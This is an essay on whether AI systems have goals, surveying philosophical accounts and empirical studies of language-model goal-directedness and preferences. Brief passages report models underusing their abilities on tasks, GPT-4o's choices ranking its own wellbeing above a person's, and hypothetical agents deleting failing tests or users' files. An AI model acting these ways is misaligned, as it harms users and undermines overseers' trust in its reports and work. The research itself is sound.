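During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as *negative feedback*, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its current state and an intended one. In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth argued that only some machines have purposes built into the way they work. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has such a purpose because it moves towards a final state, whereas a clock is useful to people but its hands don't move towards any final state.

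A thermostat and a heat-seeking missile both meet this standard. When the target drifts to one side of the missile's sensor, the fins turn the missile back towards it. A rat following a smell does much the same. A chess program is a less natural fit, because it may sacrifice its queen to win, and losing the queen takes it further from victory on any simple measure.

A system can have a goal without feedback. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat waiting at a mousehole with no mouse inside. The cat seems to have a goal, but there is no gap between cat and mouse for it to reduce. Feedback also leaves it unclear what the goal is. If a missile follows a decoy flare, it has made a mistake if its goal was to hit the aircraft, but not if its goal was to hit the hottest thing in view. It was similarly unclear whether the frog's state was about flies or about small, dark, moving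 things.

### Behaviour that an aim predicts

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. Taking the *physical stance* means using its material make-up and the laws of physics. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. Taking the *intentional stance* means assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them, as the chess computer's opponent does. Dennett holds that anything people can "usefully and voluminously" predict from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires. This is the best-known version of interpretationism.

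Many readers took Dennett to mean that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. He replied in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns" that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail. For example, "she is trying to catch the 8:15 train" summarises many movements and lets us predict that she will look for a taxi if the bus doesn't come. But two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with some exceptions that the pattern doesn't fit. Dennett accepted that there might then be no fact about which observer was right.

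List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives the intentional stance a more realist reading. He treats its success as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. He defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states, and argues that we have good reasons to think many AI systems have beliefs and desires. To the objection that these systems only run algorithms, he replies that people are also collections of cells, yet we still need to mention their aims to explain how they vote.

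List is right that describing a system's algorithm doesn't rule out describing the system in terms of goals. He also compares agency to gravity, which we believe in because it explains so much. But physicists accept gravity because it explains things better than the alternatives, and the same test should apply to goals. We can predict a thermostat just as well without mentioning goals, by saying that it switches the boiler on when the metal strip bends. And if a desire is a representation, as List says, successful predictions are only indirect evidence that a system has one.

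### A state that represents the target

Representationalists such as Fodor hold that having a goal requires an internal state that represents the outcome and combines with beliefs to select a means. A chess program that searches ahead comes close to this. It generates possible moves, works out the replies to each, and scores the positions they lead to. If it finds that moving a knight forces checkmate in two moves, it moves the knight because it has represented a position in which the opponent is checkmated.

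A thermostat's dial setting stands for a temperature, but the thermostat has only one way of reaching it. Many homing missiles turn at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to the target is changing. This usually leads to a collision, although the missile never calculates where the collision will be.

Dennett objected that a system can have an attitude that nothing inside it represents. He had heard a designer say of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful and accurate, although no line of the program mentioned bringing the queen out early. Fodor replied that only states that play a part in the program's processing count as its attitudes, and that tendencies resulting from those states do not. Fodor's view seems to describe the queen example better, because being checkmated early through habit is different from having chosen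 to take the risk.

The two views disagree most clearly about a chess version of Block's machine, which would look up a stored move for every position. An opponent could predict its moves well by assuming that it wanted to win. If successful prediction is enough for having a goal, the machine would want to win, but a representationalist would deny this because it contains only a table of moves.

### Learning from outcomes

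Fred Dretske thought that a state could represent something and control behaviour without giving the system reasons of its own. A thermostat's metal strip controls the boiler because engineers connected the two for their own reasons. But when an animal learns, an internal state comes to control its movements because of what that state indicates and because those movements had good results.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that Dretske's criteria are too broad. In *supervised learning*, engineers give a network the right answer to each example, as when it learns to label X-rays. Such a network meets the criteria because it learns to respond selectively to its inputs, but its answers don't affect which X-ray comes next. A system trained by reinforcement can learn to take an action because of what it makes possible later, such as moving a box to reach a door.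 Butlin concludes that, of the two kinds of system, only those trained by reinforcement are agents. By this standard, pretraining on a fixed body of text would not make a language model an agent, but later reinforcement learning could.

Experiments on rats show that learning from reward doesn't guarantee that the learner represents the reward. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for a particular food, then, away from the lever, made them ill after they ate it. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less than rats that had not come to dislike the food. The lever delivered nothing during this test, so the rats can't have learned from new results and evidently remembered what the lever was for. The next year, Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after the food had been paired with illness.

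Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* describes how a reinforcement learning textbook matches them to two kinds of algorithm. A *model-based* learner predicts what its actions will lead to, while a *model-free* learner relies on how well each action has turned out before. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* accepts that both kinds of learner can be agents in a minimal sense, but attributes something close to acting for reasons only to systems that use a model to search ahead.

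Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, compare model-free learners to people thinking fast and intuitively, and deny that purposeful behaviour requires planning. A driver who takes the usual road home without thinking still has the goal of getting home. But the driver would take a different road after moving house, whereas the rats with longer training kept pressing for food that had made them ill. A goal can therefore explain how a habit began even if it no longer guides the behaviour.

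These standards therefore can't be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. A chess program with hand-written rules represents its target but has learned nothing, while a rat with a fixed habit has learned from outcomes but may no longer represent them.

| Standard | Thermostat | Heat-seeking missile | Chess program that searches ahead | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reduces a gap by feedback** | Yes | Yes | Not in any simple sense | Yes, as when it follows a smell |
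| **An aim predicts it best** | No, a rule about the strip does as well | For a pilot trying to escape it, though not for its engineers | Yes | Yes |
| **Represents a target and selects means** | Has a target temperature, but no choice of means | Usually not | Yes | Yes, until the behaviour becomes a habit |
| **Learned from outcomes** | No | No | Only if it was trained by playing | Yes |

### Why every behaviour maximises something

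Economists and engineers often describe a goal with a *utility function*, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. If having a goal only meant acting to make this number as high as possible, every system would have a goal, because whatever a system does, some utility function fits it. One such function gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the examples of a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock, and a broken thermostat whose goal is to set the temperature to 20°, which is all it ever does. A utility function that gives every outcome the value 0 fits every system, because anything the system does is then equally good. So saying only that something maximises a utility function doesn't rule anything out.

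More specific claims about goals do rule things out. Suppose a rat makes 100 left or right turns in a maze and nearly always turns towards some cheese. A utility function made to fit its route would have to list all 100 turns, and would not predict the next one. "It is after the cheese" is much shorter and predicts the next turn, even if someone moves the cheese. The usual way to avoid triviality is therefore to attribute a goal only when doing so predicts behaviour better than rival descriptions, or equally well but more briefly. By this test, gravity is a better explanation of the rock's behaviour than a goal, and the bending strip is a better explanation of the thermostat's, but nobody has a manageable alternative to attributing a goal to a strong chess program.

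A drawback of this repair is that it makes having a goal seem to depend on who is predicting. Dennett imagined Martians so clever that they could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would not need to attribute goals to the broker, but he thought they would still miss something real. The broker could place the same order by telephone or in writing, and the Martians would not see what these different movements had in common.

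Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a frame. An observer has to choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Something relative to a frame can still be real. There is a fact about how fast a car is moving relative to the road, and another about how fast it is moving relative to a second car. But physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues admit that it is unclear which principles should guide the choice of frame for an agent.

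### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. They measure how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random:

goal-directedness = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the action the system takes in situation s, n is the number of actions available, and π′(d | s) is the probability that a model of a U-pursuing agent gives to that action. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what it actually does. The model need not be perfectly competent. For each achievable average level of utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the model that reaches this level while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible, and then use whichever of these models predicts the system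 best.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability p. The best model also goes towards the cheese with probability p. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit. If it does so with probability 0.9, it scores 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or 0.53 bits, and if it chooses at random, it scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they give 0.19 (0.28 bits) for a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and 0.69 (1 bit) for one that always does.

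A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure reflects how unlikely the result is to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

A thermostat can score very highly. If it checks the room once a minute and always makes the one correct choice between "on" and "off", it scores 1 bit per check, or 1,440 bits a day. A rat that makes 20 perfect choices between two paths scores only 20 bits. A high score therefore means there is a lot of evidence for a goal-like pattern, not that the system has a sophisticated goal. The formula also compares the goal only with chance, and not with the rule about the metal strip, which predicts the thermostat perfectly too. The formula is therefore only part of the repair.

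The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If they include the system's own actions, the trivial utility function becomes possible again, and any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

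Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples are weak. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, and they say that its wandering fits the goal of finding cheese as well as any other behavior could. But the formula would give the mouse a score of 0 for that goal, as it does for any system that can't affect the goal in question. They are more persuasive about how specifically to describe a goal. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

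The problem arose in an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, in which agents moved around a small grid and received a reward for reaching any of several squares. The agents went to the nearest one, so a goal of reaching only the nearest squares predicted their behaviour better than the goal the researchers had rewarded. Someone could distinguish the two goals by blocking the nearest squares and watching what an agent did next, which would mean looking beyond its usual behaviour.

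### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is exactly the right size to stop the water, but it isn't an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and because of ice, the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. Suppose the experimenters then change the probabilities so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that was after the cheese will start going left, while one that preferred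 the right will not.

The thermostat fails this test despite its high score on the formula. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because a network usually can't adapt to such a change after training.

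The definition depends on a distinction between informing a system and redesigning it. If an engineer edits a chess program so that it scores being checkmated as a win, it will start playing to lose. The edit could be seen as telling the program that the rules have changed or as giving it a new goal. The distinction is easier to draw for an agent built on a language model. If its input includes a warning that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may choose another command even though its connections haven't changed. A network can therefore adapt after training if it can take in new information about what its actions do.

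### Quasi-desires

Engineers often need to predict a model's behaviour before philosophers agree about goals. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore describes models as having *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. A system quasi-desires something if its behaviour can be appropriately interpreted as showing a desire for it. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretationists use the same condition to define real beliefs and desires, whereas Chalmers uses it only to define new words. Congdon's examples include Claude's quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

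This vocabulary is useful for many practical questions. A company that wants to know whether its coding agent will delete a failing test can ask what the agent quasi-desires. But a model that has quasi-desires may or may not also have real ones, and people have quasi-desires too, so the claim that models have *only* quasi-desires needs a further argument. The terms also don't avoid the problem of triviality, since an "appropriate" interpretation has to be defined so that rocks don't have quasi-desires.

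### Arguments against attributing desires to models

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two common arguments for denying that language models have mental states. One is that models' abilities aren't robust. For example, many models gave the stock answer to an old riddle, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even in a version where his mother was dead. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although Noah built the Ark.

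A person can have a desire without always acting on it. A man who wants to lose weight may still eat cake, because he has other desires and sometimes acts against his better judgement. But if he ate just as much as before in every situation, we would have no reason to say he wanted to lose weight. Similarly, a model that pursues an aim under one wording of a task and drops it under another might have conflicting aims or none at all.

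The other argument appeals to how models came about or how they work. The claim is that training to predict text explains everything a model writes, so beliefs and desires seem unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this would follow only if the two explanations competed and the one about training were better. Neurons explain a person's movements, but most people don't conclude that the person's desires had nothing to do with them. An explanation that appeals only to training is also uninformative because it would fit any output, just as a utility function that rewards whatever a system does would fit any behavior.

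Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training can undermine some evidence, such as a model's reports of its own experiences. A chatbot's statement "I want to help you" is weak evidence that it has a desire, for the same reason that its claim to understand English is weak evidence that it does.

They defend what they call *modest inflationism*, the view that people's readiness to talk about what models believe and want gives us some reason to take that talk seriously, provided the states are undemanding. They suggest Fodor's account as a minimum. On that account, a model with an internal state that has the right content and causal role has a desire in a lean but genuine sense, whatever else human desires involve. The appeal to how people talk is the weaker part of their case, since people also say that thermostats want things. Their replies show that neither a few odd mistakes nor the way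 engineers train models can settle whether models have beliefs and desires. But they don't show that any model meets Fodor's conditions, and most of their examples concern reasoning and knowledge.

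## Evidence of goals in today's AI systems

Saying that a coding agent wants to fix a program is informative only if the goal predicts what the agent will do when circumstances change. An agent with a goal should try another method when its usual one fails, and stop taking steps that no longer help.

### Reaching a square on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text grid showing walls, the model's position and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal one step at a time. It could see the whole grid, so it didn't have to explore. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open ground to dense mazes.

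The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open ground, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right, which would have failed in a reflected grid.

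In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, so the model could not reach the goal just by moving towards it. It had to fetch a key first, and it reached the goal in every run.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction to reach the goal.

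If the model had pursued the key only as a means of reaching the goal, it should have ignored the key when there was no door. Caution doesn't explain picking it up, because the model's input showed that there was no door. The model had probably learned from text about players who picked up keys to open doors, and reproduced the action without the reason. The rats that kept pressing a lever for food that had made them ill were similar, except that their habit came from their own past rewards. But the model left the key alone in most runs and reached the goal in 98.9% of them, so the association interfered with its pursuit of the goal without replacing it.

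In a further test, two equally short routes led to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This is weaker evidence of distraction, because the model didn't have to take a longer route to reach the key. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

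### What behaviour leaves open

A model that takes a wrong turn may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it but be wrong about where it is. In 2025 Alexis Bellot and colleagues proved limits on what an observer can infer in such cases. As Arghal and colleagues summarise the result, an observer can infer only so much about an agent's goals from its behaviour if the agent's internal model differs from its real surroundings, or if conditions have changed since the observer watched it. Rajcic and Søgaard add that uncertainty and the presence of other agents cause similar problems. Someone who sees a robot avoid a corridor may not know whether it dislikes the corridor, thinks the corridor is blocked or expects to meet another robot there.

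Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. A probe made from a small neural network got about 70% of squares right. It usually found the goal and the model's own position, but it also marked neighbouring squares, and it was worse at finding walls. Its best guesses were on average less than two squares from the true positions, even on the largest grids, so the model seems to have had a rough map of the grid.

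Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the map the probe recovered. An inaccurate map may therefore explain many of the model's errors. But one or two of the four directions usually lead towards any given square, so some mistaken moves would fit the recovered map by chance.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its internal activity. Using activity from after the model had reasoned, the probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did better on longer sequences using activity from before the reasoning, getting the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model apparently had some information about later moves before it started to reason, and reasoning made the next move clearer.

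It is still unknown whether this map and plan *cause* the model's moves. The researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model's position was different. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the places they had probed had no effect. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, altering the represented colour of one disc changed the predicted moves as expected. A representationalist would want similar evidence before saying that this model moves as it does because it represents the goal.

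### Whether models do their best

A language model that fails a task may lack the ability or may not be fully using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were unreliable, so it needed several to get a good estimate.

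The researchers first tested how well each model could estimate the height of a single block when that was the whole task. They then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building, and gave it the score

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's actual average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by fully using its abilities. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and it actually builds towers of 16.5 cm. It then scores 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

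Most of the eight models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", though still not as well as its abilities allowed, and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

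The models ranked in roughly the same order across four different tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. That could be general thoroughness rather than a goal. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals either, because Everitt and colleagues measured only its pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Its developer might also have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, and people who have goals also cut corners when they're in a hurry. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current agents may score very differently.

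### Choosing between a parrot and a policy

Models in the grid and blocks experiments were given instructions, so those experiments can't show whether models want anything that nobody has asked for. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B".

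Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. If the means are equal, the probability is 0.5. If x has a mean 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 0.84.

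A model that chose at random would contradict itself in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. The largest models did so in fewer than 1% of sets, and a single utility function predicted their choices better than it did those of smaller models. Probes could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have developed value systems.

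Forcing a model to choose can make it seem to have a preference when it doesn't. The experiments in *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended, instead of choosing. When asked what they preferred, the models gave one of these answers in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Models' choices also change with how a question is asked. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites studies in which models' judgements changed with the phrasing, the order of the options and the method of asking, and considers whether a single model's choices mix several rankings. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. This evens out a bias towards the first option, but it can't show that the model would give the same answer to a different description of the outcomes.

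In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied how good each outcome was. For example, a model that would rather protect an endangered species than build a museum should choose the protection at least as often if it becomes more effective. The researchers made seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

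On average, the models passed only 59.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1% when it reasoned step by step. Models chose the better version 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions directly, so they did not fail because they couldn't tell which was better. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3%. Models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, perhaps because the people who wrote their training text disagree about these subjects.

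The test is very strict. One small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, and many people might fail it too. The models did usually respond to improvements. But Ajayi and colleagues show that a utility function can fit a set of choices well without predicting what the model will choose when the options change a little.

### Preferences that don't motivate

A desire is supposed to lead whoever has it to act. Mazeika and colleagues tried to test this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. But the models only stated a preference and didn't have to act on it.

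Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would do better work for an outcome they preferred. They ranked outcomes for seven models based on the models' choices, and the rankings predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write competition entries in the form of essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor had promised to fund.

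| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Calling the model "world-class" at the task, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Urging the model to do well, against not urging it | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome, against no promised outcome | 40.5% |

Zhou and Ackerman found that promising models an outcome they preferred had no reliable effect on the quality of their work. The models had room to improve, since urging them to do well produced better work. They also responded to at least some promises, since their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. The models' disbelief in the sponsor could explain why preferred outcomes had no reliable effect, but the effect of harmful outcomes makes this explanation less convincing. These preferences therefore seem to be dispositions to answer questions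 in certain ways, and the study found no sign that they affect how hard a model works.

### The case for attributing desires

Goldstein and Levinstein find better evidence of goals in what agents do. They cite a study of a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or refuse. GPT-4 asked for a smaller share as the responder if it had already played the proposer. Coding agents go much further, dividing a task into parts and revising their plans when something fails. It seems natural to explain this behaviour by saying that an agent has beliefs about the code and wants to meet the user's request.

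The evidence that today's AI agents have genuine goals is still considered inconclusive, partly because users set an agent's goals. An agent also often begins a session with no memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence what it does, with no clear order of priority, and its apparent goals may be a patchwork of separate tendencies. Instability may be the most serious problem. If a slight change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as different means to a single end.

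The points about users and memory are weaker than the others. A taxi driver has the goal of reaching a destination even though the passenger chose it, and a person who can't form new memories can still have goals. The patchwork and the instability are harder to answer, because they suggest that no goal explains the behaviour as a whole.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have beliefs and desires because these models answer questions and make suggestions. A skeptic can reply that a calculator also "answers" questions, so the argument depends on whether models do so in the full sense. To defend the claim about desires, Cappelen and Dever list eight features that desires typically have and say that a system has desires if it meets enough of them, as Friedman and Duede (2026) describe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Models plausibly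 have some of these features, such as being disposed to act in ways they believe will bring about an outcome, attending to reasons for it and noticing information that bears on it. Other features involve pleasure, pain or the needs of survival, and it is much less clear that models have those, so the conclusion depends on how many features are enough.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend attributing desires to ChatGPT on interpretationist grounds. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a desire to be helpful could explain why the same chatbot writes a poem for one user and corrects another's code. This would answer the objection that chatbots behave too inconsistently to have desires, because the different behaviours would serve one aim. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest a desire to please the user. But "it wanted to help" can fit almost any answer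 after the event. To test the idea, researchers need cases where possible aims conflict, such as when a user would be pleased to hear something false.

Representationalists would also want to find the desire inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein think their question will become easier to settle because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede reply that inspection won't be enough on its own. An engineer may believe that a bridge is safe, or only assume it to get on with a plan. A probe might not distinguish these two states, but they lead to different behaviour when lives are at stake. Researchers would therefore have to observe how a state affects behaviour in many situations.

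### What would have the goals

It is also hard to say *what* has the goals. Suppose a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate over a car. If the goals belong to the model's weights, the fixed numbers that set the strength of its connections, then the weights have both the goal of a low price and the goal of a high one. People have conflicting goals too, but the model processes the buyer's and seller's negotiations separately. It seems better to say that there are two negotiators with different goals.

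Another candidate is the character that a model presents, such as the helpful assistant a company has trained it to play. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of chatbots as playing roles. They describe a game in which a chatbot claims to be thinking of an object and a user asks questions to identify it. After the chatbot reveals the object, the user can have it generate that answer again and may get a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because the model never settled on one. In their view, the model similarly keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation gradually narrows them down.

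An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want to be king of Scotland, and a model playing a character may likewise not want what the character wants. But the actor has other desires outside the play, and it is unclear whether a model has any outside its role. A model playing a spiteful assistant can also do real damage if it has access to a computer, such as deleting a user's files. Ajayi and colleagues also cite research that connects models' characters to stable patterns of internal activity, which suggests that at least some characters are more than a surface style. By Chalmers's definition, a character that behaves consistently enough has quasi-desires, whether or not it has real ones.

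One of Goldstein and Levinstein's replies to the objection from instability is that goals might instead belong to a single conversation. If someone asks a chatbot for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, there may be two agents, and the one playing chess has no goals involving poetry. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers considers which entity a user is addressing and favours a virtual one over the hardware, since a conversation can continue when the machines running it change.

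The choice of what counts as the agent affects what the experiments show. Mazeika and colleagues collected each model's choices from a large number of separate prompts. If every conversation has its own agent, no single agent had the preferences they measured, and the consistency they found belongs to the model or its character. Zhou and Ackerman measured preferences with one set of prompts and effort with another, so the preferences and the effort would belong to different agents, and it would be less surprising that the preferences failed to motivate the effort. On this view, differences between conversations don't show that an agent's desires are unstable, but each agent's desires are very short-lived.

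Engineers make some agents last longer by adding a memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* discusses *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals in ordinary English. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident had a written backstory and a growing record of what had happened to it. A program selected important and relevant memories and passed them to GPT-3.5, which wrote a plan for the day. The resident could change its plan if something unexpected happened.

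One resident's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited others, asked what they would like to do there and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of desire, the resident wanted to hold the party. It was disposed to act in ways that would bring the party about, and without that goal, its many conversations would have little in common. The resident also had a sentence stating the goal, which the surrounding program used in planning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the resident would not have desires if desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure and artificial systems can't be conscious.

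Language agents make it easier to say what has the goal. The model alone doesn't have it, since the same model also plans for residents with other goals. If an engineer replaced GPT-3.5 with a different model, the resident would still plan the party, because the goal is written in its files. Deleting that sentence from the files before the resident had acted on it would presumably remove the goal. The best candidate is therefore the combination of model, program and files.

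But a person wrote the sentence, and its words get their meanings from English speakers. If the sentence works only as a note on a kitchen table does, its intentionality is derived. There is a stronger case that the resident has the goal if the model uses the sentence to form an internal representation of the party, and that representation then guides its plans. The resident's behaviour in Smallville doesn't show which of these is happening, so researchers would have to look inside the model while it was planning.

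## Whether real goals require life, evolution or feeling

Someone could accept every experimental result about an AI agent's plans and internal states and still deny that its goals are its own. People who deny this argue that the goals came from its makers, or that the agent has nothing to lose, did not evolve, or feels nothing.

These reasons may be relevant to whose goals they are, how the machine will behave, or both. A burglar facing a robot guard needs to know whether the robot will chase him, but not whether the chase matters to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this difference in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they argue that people can reason about an advanced AI as though it had desires, even though it has none.

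### Borrowed purposes

When a coding agent installs a missing piece of software, it does so because a user asked for a working program. It seems natural to say that the user wants the software installed and the agent is only carrying out the user's wishes. The general argument is:

1. People give a machine its main goal, for purposes of their own.
2. The machine adopts other goals only as means to that one.
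3. A goal that comes from someone else's purposes is not the machine's own.
4. So none of a machine's goals are its own.

Dennett replied to this kind of argument in 1987 with a story about a man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to sleep in a capsule for the next 400 years. If the capsule stays in one place, its power may fail or someone may want the land, so he builds a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and deal with other robots competing for the same supplies. Nobody will be awake to instruct it, so it must be able to set its own sub-goals. It might spend a century on a project the man would have thought foolish, or another robot might persuade it to abandon him.

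If the argument above shows that the robot has no goals of its own, it shows the same about humans. Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, points out that human bodies are also survival machines, which natural selection shaped to preserve genes. Hunger, fear and ambition helped to do this, much as the robot's sub-goals help to preserve the sleeper, so human purposes would be borrowed from genes just as the robot's are borrowed from the sleeper. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed this idea as too radical when the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

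Genes are molecules and, unlike the sleeper, have no purposes for anyone to borrow, but it is hard to see why this difference should matter. A child's wish to be polite is the child's own even though the parents instilled it, and it would still be the child's own if they had chosen genes that produced it. So the third premise is false if it means that a goal can't belong to anyone who got it from a designer.

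A better version of the premise is that a goal is borrowed if it *still* depends on what someone else wants. The vending machine in Panama meets this condition, because what counts as a mistake changes with its owners. The robot doesn't seem to, because it would go on guarding the capsule and looking for power if the sleeper died and it failed to notice. A coding agent is a harder case, since its user can replace its goal by typing a sentence, and unlike a taxi driver, it may have no other wants that stay the same.

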